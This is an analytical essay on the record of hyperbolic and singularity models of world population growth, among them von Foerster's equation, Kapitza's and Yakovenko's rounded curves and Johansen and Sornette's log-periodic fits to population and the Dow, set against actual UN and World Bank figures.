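The equation did well against earlier forecasts, which had often been far too low. In 1951 the UN projected that world population in 1980 would be between 3.0 and 3.6 billion. The equation gave 4.0 billion, and the UN now puts the total at 4.4 billion. Von Foerster and his colleagues were right that many demographers had underestimated growth.

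By the time their paper appeared, however, the UN had revised its projections. Its 1958 report, *The Future Growth of World Population*, gave a middle projection of about 3.8 billion for 1975 and 6.3 billion for 2000. The next table compares this projection with the equation's, using mid-year figures.

| Year | Actual (billions) | Error of the 1958 UN projection | Error of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
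| 1975 | 4.07 | −6% | −11% |
| 2000 | 6.17 | +2% | +14% |

The UN projection was closer to the actual total in both 1975 and 2000. If it grew at a steady rate between those years, the equation was more accurate only from about 1992 to 1994, when its rising forecast passed the actual total. After 2000 the equation was no longer competitive.

The UN's accurate projection for 2000 was partly luck. The UN expected too little growth before 1975 and too much afterwards, and the two errors largely cancelled out. Between 1975 and 2000, it projected growth of about 2.0% a year and the equation implied 2.6%, while population actually grew by 1.7%. The UN's error in the growth rate was about a third of the equation's.

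A much simpler exponential forecast would also have been more accurate than the equation in every row of the first table after 1960. Someone in 1960 could have taken the correct population for that year and projected it forward at the average growth rate of the 1950s, 1.9% a year. The result would have been within about 1% of the true population in 1970, 1980 and 1990, but 5% too high in 2000, 11% too high in 2010 and 20% too high in 2020.

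That comparison is slightly unfair, because it uses today's estimates of population and growth in the 1950s, which nobody had in 1960. With a growth rate of 1.7%, the exponential forecast would have been 6% too low in 1990, and the equation would have been closer by about one percentage point. The exponential forecast would still have been much closer in 2000. Even so, the result is awkward for the equation, because its distinctive prediction was that growth would keep accelerating, and leaving the acceleration out would have produced a better forecast for most of the next sixty years.

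### Why growth slowed

The gap between birth and death rates widened after the Second World War, then began to narrow in the mid-1960s as birth rates fell faster than death rates. This was the later part of the demographic transition, which much of Europe had already gone through.

In the early 1960s women had about five children on average. The average was 3.3 by 1990 and has since fallen to 2.3, according to *Global population to peak this century*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the 2024 UN estimates. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, roughly the number of children per woman a generation needs to replace itself where few people die young.

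For the equation to hold, birth rates had to move in the opposite direction. The equation gave population growth of 3.75% in 2000. With about 9 deaths per thousand people that year, such growth would have required about 46 births per thousand, but there were about 22.

Total population kept rising rapidly because the large generations born in the 1950s and 1960s grew up and had children of their own, which kept the number of births high even as families became smaller. The world added 75 million people in 1974, when the growth rate dropped below the equation's. The yearly addition rose to a peak of almost 94 million in 1990, so anyone counting people in the 1980s could reasonably have thought that the population explosion was still speeding up. The UN projects an addition of 69 million for 2026.

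The change was visible in growth rates. In June 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *Not so many of us after all?* reported that the UN saw a "probably irreversible" downward tendency in growth rates since the mid-1960s. That was six years before Umpleby's letter and twelve years before the total fell below the curve.

There is less agreement on what made people want or have fewer children. In the Los Angeles Times' *25 Years After 'Limits to Growth,' the Earth Betters the Experts*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen gave most weight to women's education and employment. The number of economically active women for every 100 economically active men rose from 37 in 1970 to 62 in 1990. The article also credits China's one-child policy and foreign aid for family planning. Bangladesh, for example, had 36,000 women distributing contraceptives in the countryside, where there had been none in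 1972.

Cohen's figures show that women's work and smaller families spread at the same time, but not how much of the decline came from work. Having fewer children also makes it easier to take a job. The effect of government policy is just as hard to isolate. World growth fell below the equation's rate about six years before China introduced the one-child policy around 1980, but the Chinese government had been pressing couples to have fewer children since the early 1970s, so coercion may have contributed to the earlier slowdown too.

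The world has come close to the family size that the 1960 paper's peoplo-stat was meant to enforce. Some governments used pressure or force, but fertility fell as much or more in many other countries that used neither.

The slowdown also shows that the link from better technology to faster population growth, one half of Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas, stopped holding. Technology continued to improve after the 1960s, but people increasingly used the gains to live better instead of raising larger families. The population record is therefore strong evidence against extrapolating the old relation between technology and population, but much weaker evidence about whether more people produce more ideas.

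### When population may peak

The United Nations (2024) projects that the population growth rate will keep falling, reaching 0.5% in 2046. Population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then declines to about 10.2 billion by 2100. That is 700 million fewer than the UN projected for 2100 ten years earlier.

In 2024, John Wilmoth, then head of the UN's population division, put the chance that world population would peak before 2100 at about 80% (Los Angeles Times, *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*). A decade earlier, the UN's estimate was around 30%. Such a large change is a reason for some caution about the date of the peak, which depends on how many children people not yet born will choose to have.

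The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University expect the peak much sooner. In a paper posted in August 2026, they project a maximum of 9.0 billion in 2056. The Chinese news outlet 红星新闻, in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), reports their estimate that world fertility may have fallen to 2.2 children per woman or lower in 2026. That could put it below the global replacement level, which is slightly above 2.1, for the first time. The economists found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting recovery in any.

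The UN projects 9.9 billion people in 2056, so the two projections differ by almost a billion by then. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after fertility becomes very low. The UN's method assumes that it eventually levels off or recovers slightly, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no evidence of that yet. Their reading fits the recent data better, but it extends a current trend several decades into the future, which is where the 1960 equation failed.

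The Overpopulation Project, which campaigns for smaller populations, warns, however, that cuts to family planning aid could lead to tens of millions of additional unintended births. The world currently adds 69 million people a year, so that would be roughly a year's growth and would probably have little effect on when the population peaks. A lasting rise in fertility in the poorest countries would matter much more, and the cuts have also made such a rise harder to detect, because they interrupted the surveys that many of those countries rely on to measure births.

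## Kapitza's and Yakovenko's curves that level off or peak

World population followed a hyperbola fairly closely for more than two centuries, then departed from it. Two physicists have tried to modify the hyperbola so that it still fits the past but stays finite. Sergey Kapitza, of the Institute for Physical Problems in Moscow, published a curve that levels off, first in 1992 and then in revised versions until 2013. In 2025 Victor Yakovenko, of the University of Maryland, published one that peaks and then falls. Both curves add one constant to the simple hyperbola, a number of years τ (tau) that sets how early the curve begins to bend away from it.

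### Kapitza's formula

On a simple hyperbola, N = C/(t0 − t), the number of people added each year is C/(t0 − t)², which becomes infinite at t0. Kapitza added τ² to the bottom of that fraction:

dN/dt = C/((t1 − t)² + τ²).

The bottom can no longer shrink to zero. Its smallest value is τ², in the year t1, so t1 is the year of fastest growth, when the world adds C/τ² people. After t1 the yearly additions shrink again, in a mirror image of their rise. Adding them all up gives the population:

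N = (C/τ) arccot((t1 − t)/τ).

Arccot, the inverse cotangent, is an angle in radians. It is close to 0 in the distant past, π/2 in the year t1 and close to π in the distant future. The population therefore approaches a ceiling of πC/τ and reaches exactly half of that in t1. Long before t1, the formula is nearly the same as the old hyperbola, which goes to infinity in t1.

Kapitza (2006), in *Global Population Blow-Up and After*, a report to the Club of Rome, put C at 173 billion, t1 at 2000 and τ at 45 years. With these values, growth peaks at about 86 million people a year and population levels off at about 12 billion.

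Kapitza took τ to reflect the length of a human life. Hyperbolic growth has no time scale of its own, since the same rule applies whether a doubling takes a thousand years or fifty. He argued that the rule must break down when the changes it requires take as little time as a generation. He compared this to the way the simple gas laws stop working when the size of the molecules begins to matter.

Kapitza got the 45 years by fitting τ to population figures, mainly those since 1955, not by using mortality statistics. He interpreted the result as a lifespan. The review *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* describes τ as the lifespan of a generation and calls his approach the most insightful of the empirical ones.

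Kapitza also applied τ to the beginning of human history. He assumed that the earliest population grew by at least one person every τ years, and his model puts the origin of humanity at 4.4 million years ago, a date he found very plausible. This is weak support, because the date depends only on the square root of τ. In his table, a τ of 25 years gives 3.5 million years and a τ of 55 gives 4.9 million.

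A lifespan is also not enough to explain a ceiling on population. A limit on how fast people can multiply would stop the percentage growth rate from rising, but a population growing steadily at that maximum rate would still grow exponentially. It would level off only if births fell to the number of deaths, and the formula includes neither births nor deaths.

### How Kapitza's forecasts did

Kapitza (1992), in *A mathematical model for global population growth*, expected population to level off at 15 billion. He noted that demographers considered 12 billion possible within 100 to 150 years. In 1996 he predicted that population would grow fastest in 2007, using a version of the model with τ = 42 years and a ceiling of 14 billion. He later moved the date to 2000 and lowered the ceiling to 12 billion.

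Kapitza's first date for the peak was 17 years too late and his second was ten years too late. In the World Bank series the largest yearly addition was 91.6 million people, between mid-1989 and mid-1990, and the UN's figures also put the peak in 1990. The peak had already passed when he published his first paper, though this was hard to see at the time because in 1991 the UN expected additions to exceed 100 million a year before 2000.

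The year 2000 fits the data better as the middle of a plateau than as a peak. The world's population grew by between 82 and 92 million people in every year from 1981–82 to 2017–18, a period centered on 2000. Kapitza's curve peaks too sharply, with increases of only 74 million at either end of the plateau. Annual growth in 2000 was in a shallow dip between the peak of 1990 and a second high of 89.8 million in 2011–12.

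His population figures were more accurate. The next table compares both versions, in billions, with the World Bank's mid-year estimates. The last column gives the conventional population projections for these years that Kapitza printed beside his models.

| Year | World Bank | Kapitza, t1 = 2007 | Kapitza, t1 = 2000 | Conventional figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.16 | 6.22 (+1.0%) | 6.04 (−2.0%) | 6.07 (−1.4%) |
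| 2010 | 7.00 | 7.27 (+3.8%) | 6.88 (−1.8%) | 6.83 (−2.4%) |
| 2020 | 7.85 | 8.28 (+5.5%) | 7.65 (−2.6%) | 7.56 (−3.7%) |
| 2025 | 8.22 | 8.75 (+6.5%) | 7.99 (−2.8%) | 7.90 (−3.9%) |

The version centred on 2000 stayed within 3% of the actual population for 25 years, and from 2010 it was closer than the conventional figures. A straight line would have been more accurate. Starting from the population in 2000 and adding 83.5 million people a year, the latest yearly increase at the time, gives 8.25 billion for 2025, an error of 0.4%. This comparison uses today's estimates, which nobody had in 2000. But Kapitza's curve is almost straight for a decade or two on either side of t1, so its accuracy in this period is little evidence for the arccotangent.

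Kapitza's model could match the height of the peak in the percentage growth rate or the slowdown that followed, but not both. On his curve, growth peaks at 1.6% in 1981, whereas the UN's figures show a peak of 2.28% in 1963. He set aside the fast growth between 1950 and 1970 as a short post-war episode. In his table, reducing τ to 33 years raises the peak growth rate to 2.2%, but it also puts the largest yearly additions to world population in 2017 and the ceiling at 18 billion.

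It is too early to judge Kapitza's ceiling of 12 billion, but it is well above the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion, and Kapitza's earlier figures were higher still. For 2100, Kapitza's last version gives 10.5 billion, close to the UN's 10.2 billion, but it has the population still growing by 14 million a year, while the UN has it falling. In a later essay, Kapitza kept to a range of 10 to 12 billion but noted that the UN had lowered its figure for 2300 to about 9 billion.

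The formula also sets the ceiling at twice the population in year t1. A t1 of 2007 gives about 14 billion, and a t1 of 2000 gives about 12 billion. Doubling the population of 1990, when yearly additions actually peaked, gives 10.6 billion, which is close to the UN's projected maximum. The forecast therefore depends on yearly additions falling in the same way as they rose, and in 1992 or 2006 there was almost no evidence about how they would fall.

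### Yakovenko's peak in 2030

The hyperbola that Yakovenko fitted to 1700–2000, with its singularity date of 2030, has C at 263 billion. (His full formula also includes a small constant growth rate of 0.17% a year, which matters mainly in the early part of the period.) He then rounded off the population itself instead of the yearly additions:

N = C/√((t0 − t)² + τ²).

The square root is the long side of a right-angled triangle whose two short sides are τ and the time remaining until t0. As t0 approaches, one short side shrinks to zero, but the long side is never shorter than τ. The population therefore peaks at C/τ in the year t0 and then declines. Physicists call this shape an avoided crossing, in which a curve approaches a line but turns away just before meeting it.

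The best fit has a τ of 32 years. On this curve, world population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062, the same as in 1998.

Yakovenko used the World Bank's series, which runs slightly below the UN's, and warned that his fit might not apply to the UN's figures. The Bank's latest estimate is 8.215 billion for mid-2025, 15 million below his maximum of 8.23 billion. Population had grown by 74.5 million over the previous year and at that pace would have passed his maximum in September 2025, but the Bank has no figure for mid-2026 yet to confirm this. On the UN's figures, reproduced by Statistics Times, population had already reached 8.232 billion in mid-2025.

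By December 2026 the population was probably about 1% above the predicted maximum. The error in growth is much larger. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, Yakovenko's curve rises by about 43 million people, little more than half the actual increase. Our World in Data estimates that there are 132 million births and 63 million deaths a year. For population to peak in 2030, that gap of 69 million would have to close in about four years.

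The decline after the peak is even less plausible. Between 2030 and 2062 the curve falls by 2.4 billion people, an average of 75 million a year. At the present number of deaths, the population would not fall that fast even if nobody had children. Deaths will increase as the world's population ages, but even if they averaged 95 million a year, births would have to average about 20 million, less than a sixth of today's number.

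The UN projects that the population will rise to 9.9 billion in 2056, when Yakovenko's curve has fallen to 6.4 billion. Even Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's much lower projection gives 9.0 billion for that year.

Yakovenko anticipates this objection, replying that the UN has been moving its expected peak closer to the present and will probably keep doing so. He adds that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. But a peak in 2045 would mean his formula is wrong, because he reports that with a singularity date of 2040 or 2050, no value of τ makes it fit the data since 2000.

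### The same date for carbon dioxide

Yakovenko also forecasts that annual carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions will peak in 2030. He found that between 1700 and 2000 the amount of CO2 in the air rose almost in proportion to population, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. After 2000 it rose by more than that per additional billion, because population growth slowed while CO2, which stays in the air for centuries, kept accumulating.

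Yakovenko therefore needed a curve that never falls for CO2, and he chose Kapitza's arccotangent. The fitted concentration is 260 parts per million plus 116 times arccot((2030 − t)/40). It rises fastest in 2030, by 2.9 parts per million a year, and slows to half that rate by 2070. Yakovenko treats this yearly rise as a measure of emissions.

Yakovenko took the year 2030 in the CO2 formula from the population fit and estimated only the other constants from the CO2 data, so the two matching peaks don't independently confirm each other. The yearly rise in atmospheric CO2 also depends on how much the oceans and plants absorb, so it need not peak in the same year as emissions. Emissions were still increasing when Yakovenko wrote, and nobody can check this forecast until some years after 2030.

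### Yakovenko's objection to Kapitza

Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's formula for population because its t1 doesn't match the date he gets from earlier population data. Long before t1, Kapitza's curve is a simple hyperbola that would become infinite in t1. If t1 is 2000 or 2007, a plot of 1/N for the earlier centuries, extended forward, should therefore reach zero in that year, but Yakovenko's line reaches zero in 2030. He thinks Kapitza missed the contradiction because he never plotted 1/N.

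Kapitza knew that the unrounded hyperbola diverged around 2025, and he described the move to 2000 as an expected effect of removing a singularity. But his formula cannot produce such a shift by itself, since its early part always follows a hyperbola that diverges at t1. To move t1 to 2000 he had to change C as well, which worsened the fit to the early twentieth century. His curve is 9% above his own population figure for 1920 and 10% above the one for 1950.

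Kapitza attributed such a gap to the two world wars, which he said had upset the system and lowered world population by 8 to 10%. The gap in 1950 was about 260 million people, more than twice the usual estimates of deaths in the two wars, although births that never happened would account for some of the rest. Yakovenko's objection seems right.

Yakovenko's own curve has a similar problem, which is hard to see on the 1/N plot. In numbers of people, the hyperbola he fitted to 1700–2000 gives 3.5 billion for 1960, against an actual 3.0 billion, and 8.5 billion for 2000, which is 39% too high. Population had left that hyperbola decades before 2000, when he says the slowdown began. Rounding off the curve removes most of the error, leaving it 8% too high in 1960, 5% too low in 1990 and almost exact in 2020.

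Yakovenko's formula also has a year of fastest absolute growth, although he does not discuss it. That year is 2007, τ/√2 (about 23) years before the population peaks, and the formula has about 100 million people added that year. Kapitza's original forecast gave the same year. In Yakovenko's formula, the percentage growth rate peaks at about 1.6% in 1998, 35 years after the actual peak. Any objection to Kapitza's forecast based on the timing of the slowdown also applies to Yakovenko's.

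### What the extra constant adds

Adding τ makes an impossible forecast possible and fits the years since 1970 much better. It helps much less with predicting the future, because the choice of formula determines what the curve does after the turning point. The next table gives the population forecasts from three of these curves, in billions.

| Curve | 2025 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 | Distant future |
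|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapitza, t1 = 2007 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Kapitza, t1 = 2000 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Yakovenko | 8.1 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

The last two curves differ by less than 2% in 2025 and by a factor of almost three in 2100. Both round off a hyperbola with a single constant. Kapitza's formula makes the yearly increase in population symmetrical around the turning point, so the population levels off. Yakovenko's makes the population itself nearly symmetrical, so it falls about as steeply as it rose, and in his full formula it eventually settles near 443 million. It is impossible to tell from population figures before the turning point which symmetry, if any, is right.

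Yakovenko's curve may turn out to be closer in general shape than Kapitza's. According to IISD, a quarter of the world's people already live in a country whose population has peaked. But this evidence for a peak doesn't depend on his curve, and the UN projects a far gentler decline in world population than he does.

Yakovenko derives the peak from an equation in which population growth is proportional to N² multiplied by the cosine of an angle that widens as the population grows. While the angle is small, its cosine is close to 1 and growth is hyperbolic. At 90 degrees the cosine is zero and the population peaks. Beyond that the cosine is negative and the population falls. This would explain the turning point if the angle stood for something that causes births to fall or deaths to rise. Yakovenko tentatively identifies it with the excess CO2 in the air, but the evidence for this link is a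 similarity between two fitted curves, one with a τ of 32 years and the other with a τ of 40.

Human lifespan does not determine the constant τ either. Kapitza equated a lifespan with τ, which was 45 years in his fit, while Yakovenko equated it with 2τ, which was 64 years in his. Both numbers sound reasonable as lifespans, so a wide range of fitted values would have been compatible with the idea.

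Bradshaw (2026) fitted a third formula, a Ricker logistic model in which the growth rate falls as the population rises, to the period since 1962, when the world entered that pattern. It projects a population of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. That is at least about 1.5 billion above the UN's maximum and roughly twice the highest value on Yakovenko's curve after 2060.

Kapitza's own table shows how hard it was to estimate τ from population data before the slowdown was well under way. It includes five versions with values of τ from 25 to 45 years, all of which give between 5.2 and 5.3 billion people for 1990. Their ceilings range from 12 to 25 billion, and their figures for 2025 from 8.0 to 13.5 billion. The actual population in 2025 rules out most of these versions, but the 1990 total alone would have given almost no basis for choosing between them at the time.

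## Johansen and Sornette's 2001 forecasts for population, output and the Dow

Kapitza and Yakovenko modified the hyperbola so that it never becomes infinite. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, physicists at the University of California, Los Angeles, kept the singularity and looked for one at the same date in population, world output and stock prices. In 2001 they estimated the date as 2052, plus or minus ten years.

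Johansen and Sornette's short 2000 draft, *The End of the Growth Era?*, used only population and the Dow and gave the date as 2058 ± 5. The 2001 version added world output and five more stock indices. One of the dates moved by 17 years between the two versions and another by 68, although the data had hardly changed. Sornette later repeated the forecast in *Why Stock Markets Crash*, putting the "end of the growth era" around 2050.

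### The data

Johansen and Sornette used 18 United Nations figures for population, from the year 0 to 1998. One variant adds a 19th, the UN's estimate that world population reached six billion in October 1999. For world output, they used DeLong's series from the year 1 onwards.

Their longest market series was the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which began in 1896 and is an index of 30 "blue-chip" American companies, according to CNN's *Dow Jones Industrial Average Fast Facts* (2026). The Foundation for the Study of Cycles had extended it back to 1790 using other American stocks, which gave about 2,500 monthly values. The other indices were the S&P from 1871, a Latin American index from 1938, and three from 1920, one each for Europe, the world, and the developed markets outside North America.

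Johansen and Sornette thought it remarkable that their fits to population, output and six stock indices all gave roughly the same date, but the eight series are far from independent. DeLong's early output figures come largely from population estimates, and a world stock index contains many of the same shares as the American and European ones. Johansen and Sornette also chose the Dow partly because the United States was "arguably" the most successful capitalist country, and such a country's stock market is likely to show faster growth than a typical one.

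Johansen and Sornette fitted the logarithm of the stock indices and gave inflation as one reason. But taking a logarithm does not remove inflation. Steady inflation adds a straight line to the logarithm, and rising inflation adds an upward bend. American consumer prices were lower in 1900 than in 1800, then rose about twentyfold over the next hundred years, so part of the Dow's acceleration comes from the acceleration in general prices.

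### A power law with the date chosen in advance

Johansen and Sornette began by choosing a singularity date and reading the exponent k off a logarithmic plot of each series. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and 2040, 2050 and 2060 for output and the stock indices. For the Dow, k was 0.68, 0.77 and 0.86 for the three dates, and for the S&P it was 1.10, 1.25 and 1.40.

These plots can't show which date is right, because a later date comes with a larger k. Yakovenko fairly calls the population dates arbitrarily selected, but at this stage Johansen and Sornette were mainly checking that a power law was a reasonable description.

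Johansen and Sornette compared the exponents for the stock indices, which lie around 1, with the k = 1 that Kremer's model gives for population and output. The comparison doesn't work, because Kremer's exponent describes the number of people, while theirs describes the logarithm of a share index. An index whose logarithm follows a hyperbola rises far more steeply than any hyperbola. With k = 0.77 and a date of 2050, an index that followed the curve directly would have risen less than fourfold between 1790 and 2000, far less than the Dow did.

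### Letting the computer choose the date

Next they let a computer search for the date and the exponent together. The table shows the results from both versions of the paper, along with those for the curve with a wave added.

| Fit | Population | Dow |
|---|---|---|
| Free date, draft | 2095 | mid-2000 |
| Free date, 2001 version | 2078 | 2068 |
| Free date with a wave | 2056 | 2053 |

The two population fits use the same 19 figures and have the same typical error, about 110 million people. The draft has k = 2.13 and the later version has k = 1.9. Their dates differ by 17 years, but the data give no reason to prefer either.

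For the Dow, the draft's search stopped at a singularity date of 2000.4, a few months after the last data point. Johansen and Sornette dismissed this date as "not credible" because simple power-law fits to noisy data are unreliable at locating a singularity. They may have been right to distrust it, but the 2001 version uses the same formula to give 2068, which fits slightly worse (a typical error of 0.307 instead of 0.294, measured on the logarithm). The Dow had peaked in January 2000 and did not pass that level again until October 2006, so the rejected date was close to a real turning point.

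### Adding a wave

Their preferred curves add a log-periodic oscillation, a wave whose cycles shorten by a fixed ratio as the singularity approaches. For population the formula is

N = A + B(t0 − t)^(−k) + C(t0 − t)^(−k) cos(ω ln(t0 − t) + φ).

The first two terms are the ordinary power law. The cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, so that time shrinks by a factor of e^(2π/ω) over each full cycle. In the fit that includes October 1999, ω is about 6.5 and the factor is about 2.6. The wave peaks in roughly 1519, 1856 and 1984, at gaps of 337 and 128 years, and the next peak would come 48 years later, in 2032. The wave raises or lowers the curve by about 8%.

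Physicists have found such waves in the fracture of materials and in models of fluid flow and black holes. Johansen and Sornette had also reported them in stock prices over the one to eight years before crashes. Looking for them in two thousand years of population data was a large step, which they justified mainly by the general theory of systems near a critical point, such as a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism.

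Adding the wave cuts the typical error from 110 million people to 30 million. That improvement is too large to attribute merely to a few extra constants, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the wave is real. The fit minimises errors in numbers of people, so it gives much more weight to the large populations of recent decades than to those of the Middle Ages. Growth slowed after about 1970, which no plain power law can follow. Much of the improvement probably comes from the wave, which has a crest in 1984, bending the curve to match that slowdown.

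The formula has seven adjustable constants and is fitted to at most 19 data points. Johansen and Sornette argued that A, B and C should not count as free, because the computer calculates them from the other four by solving three equations. But those equations also contain the population data, so A, B and C still help the curve fit.

Johansen and Sornette looked for further evidence by subtracting the power law from the data and testing the remainder for a regular oscillation. The test found a weak peak at about the expected frequency. Its height for the 19 points was 4.5, and if that is in the usual units, random noise would produce a peak as high about one time in five. The test was also not independent of the fit with the wave, because the subtracted power law came from that fit.

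The formula for the Dow is more elaborate, with nine constants, because it lets the frequency of the wave drift. Many different values of these constants fit almost equally well, so Johansen and Sornette kept only the five fits whose constants resembled those from earlier crashes or suited the length of the series.

| Singularity date | ω | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 2053 | 6.5 | 0.23582 |
| 2046 | 5.3 | 0.23584 |
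| 2067 | 6.8 | 0.23644 |
| 2009 | 5.5 | 0.27459 |
| 2007 | 4.8 | 0.27461 |

The three best fits have errors within 0.3% of each other, but their dates span 21 years. The match between 2053 for the Dow and 2056 for population, which the paper treats as striking, depends on picking the top row.

It would be generous to count the last two rows as predictions of the financial crisis of 2007–2009. They were the worst of the five fits, and a list of five dates has a good chance of including one near a crash.

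The two fits to the Dow differ in both the date of the singularity and what happens then. On the 2053 curve, the natural logarithm of the index reaches 25.1, which corresponds to about 80 billion points, and only the growth rate becomes infinite. On the 2068 curve, the index itself becomes infinite.

### Where "2052 ± 10" came from

To test how stable the population date was, Johansen and Sornette repeated the fit with the wave on eight versions of the series. Three leave out the earliest one, two or three figures, three leave out the latest one, two or three, and one adds October 1999. Seven of the eight dates lie between 2043 and 2062, within the range 2052 ± 10. The data ending in 1970 gave 2034, well outside that range.

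This spread measures how much removing a few points from one short series changes the date. Twelve of the original 18 figures appear in all eight versions. Any mistake in those twelve, or in the formula, shifts every date in the same direction. Johansen and Sornette's own dates from the plain power law, 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow, also fall outside the margin.

The dates are much less scattered than they look, because most of the variation comes from the year in which the data end.

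| Last year of data | Singularity date | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Used in 1970, this method would have given a singularity date 28 years earlier than the one it gave in 1999. The date moved later almost as fast as time passed, and the shift was nearly three times the stated margin of error. The final row adds one figure to the row above it, and that figure moved the date by six years, whereas removing early figures changed it by no more than three. When a predicted date keeps moving later, growth is most likely falling behind the fitted curve. A margin of error calculated from those dates can't allow for that.

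### How the population curve did

The constants of the fit that includes October 1999 are precise enough to calculate its predictions for later years. The table compares these predictions with the World Bank's mid-year figures.

| Year | Curve with the wave (billions) | World Bank (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7.0 | 7.0 | about 0% |
| 2020 | 9.9 | 7.85 | +26% |
| 2025 | 12.8 | 8.2 | +55% |

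The curve closely matched the actual population in 2010, but it treated the slowdown of the late twentieth century as the falling side of a wave, after which growth would speed up again. It has population growing by 1.5% a year in 1999, 2.3% in 2010 and 5.4% in 2025, whereas actual growth fell throughout that period, to 0.84%. Like the 1960 equation, the curve started slightly too low, and its growth rate went wrong before its total did.

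### How the Dow forecasts did

The Dow was at around 11,000 in early 2000, and the 2053 curve put it at 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. In the 2001 version, Johansen and Sornette added that extrapolating closer to the singularity called for a "hand-full of salt".

From its start at about 41 points in May 1896 to the end of 1999, the Dow grew by an average of 5.6% a year. The next table projects a plain exponential at that rate from 11,000 at the start of 2000 and compares it with the Dow's first close above each level.

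| Dow level | Johansen and Sornette | Exponential at 5.6% | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 2018 | late 2021 | November 2021 |
| 40,000 | 2020 | autumn 2023 | May 2024 |
| 100,000 | 2026 | 2040 | not yet |

The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600, so it did not reach the 36,000–40,000 range in the forecast years. A forecast that is three or four years off after two decades is still respectable, and better than some popular forecasts of the time. The financial adviser David Elias expected 40,000 around 2016, and the investment strategist Charles Kadlec expected 100,000 in 2020. Johansen and Sornette cited both men's books, along with *Dow 36,000*, as consistent with their curve.

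The forecast for 2026 failed badly. The Dow closed at 50,760.79 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). It would have to almost double in four weeks to reach 100,000. The exponential gives about 47,600 for that day, 6% too low.

The exponential did well partly because of the starting year chosen for its average growth rate. The Dow grew by about 8.4% a year between the end of 1949 and the end of 1999, and projecting that rate forward would have given roughly 97,000 by now, an error as large as the curve's. There was no obvious reason in 2000 to prefer the longer average. But the curve, unlike an exponential, predicted that growth would keep accelerating, from under 7% a year up to 2019 to about 14% a year between then and 2026. Since the end of 1999 the Dow has grown by 5.7% a year, almost exactly its average for the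 previous century and well below its average for the second half of that century.

### Does a slowdown confirm the singularity?

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing for thirty years. Their answer was that nature contains no true singularities, because friction or the limited size of a system always rounds them off. Their example is Euler's disk, a heavy coin spun on a table. As the coin settles, it rolls round faster and faster, and in the ideal equations it completes infinitely many turns in a finite time. In reality, air resistance and contact with the table stop it just before that, but the equations correctly predict the acceleration and when it ends.

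On this view, the fall in population growth since 1970 is a sign that humanity has entered the "critical region" around the singularity. The slowdown began about 80 years before the predicted singularity, but that is only 4% of the two thousand years in the data. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, gave the same answer to the demographers who had attacked the 1960 paper. They argued that the critics had taken the singularity literally and missed that it signals a transition to a new regime.

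The general point is sound, since a model can describe an acceleration correctly and fail only near the end. But the 4% figure depends on where the data begin. Eighty years would be under 1% of the span for a series starting in 10,000 BCE, and about 30% for one starting in 1790, like the Dow.

As with the 1960 equation, doublings are a better measure than years. On a curve with k = 1.4 and a date of 2052, population doubles between six and seven times from the year 0 to 1970, then about nine more times by 2051. Actual population left the curve before most of these doublings, whereas Euler's disk follows its equations through many ever-faster turns. Physicists can also estimate when friction should take over from measurements of the disk and the surface. Johansen and Sornette give no such estimate for population, so their appeal to friction could be used to excuse a slowdown at almost any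 time.

It is also unclear what the date now refers to. If a change that began in 1970 counts as the transition expected in 2052, a change 82 years after 2052 should presumably count too, and the forecast then covers every year from 1970 to 2134. The possible futures in the 2001 paper are just as broad, and include a severe recession, a smooth transition to a society that values knowledge above material wealth, and the settlement of other planets followed by another singularity centuries later. The slowdown was already in the data, so it cannot count as a successful prediction.

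A shorter-term forecast by Sornette had a similar problem. *Bear market to return with a vengeance, says physicist* reports his prediction that the S&P 500 would probably begin to slide by the end of 2003 and lose around 30% before recovering in early 2005. But the index rose in 2004. Sornette dropped the forecast for the United States, and CXO Advisory, a firm that reviews investment research, quotes his tentative explanation that action by the Federal Reserve had "perturbed the fingerprints" of the pattern. He may have been right, since central banks do move markets, but the forecast is hard to test if any strong outside influence can excuse its failure.

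Sornette's later work on carbon dioxide shows that evidence can change a diagnosis of this kind. In 2011 Hüsler and Sornette found that the amount in the air was most likely accelerating towards a singularity. *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics* (2014) compared the same two kinds of curve, exponential and hyperbolic, and found that the acceleration had ended in 1990. The diagnosis changed because the growth rate had fallen, whereas in 2001 Johansen and Sornette had counted a falling population growth rate as a sign that the singularity was near.

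The 2011 paper also reported that population growth had stopped slowing and was settling at about 1.0% a year, and it called official projections of a levelling-off near nine billion optimistic. At a steady 1.0%, the world would have more than 13 billion people in 2079. The 2014 paper reported the same plateau. Growth has since fallen below that level, so the slowdown had not ended. Sornette's exponents have changed between papers, as have his dates. For 1850–1965 the 2011 paper found growth per person rising with roughly the square of population, which means k = 0.5, compared with 1.2 to 1.9 in the 2001 paper.

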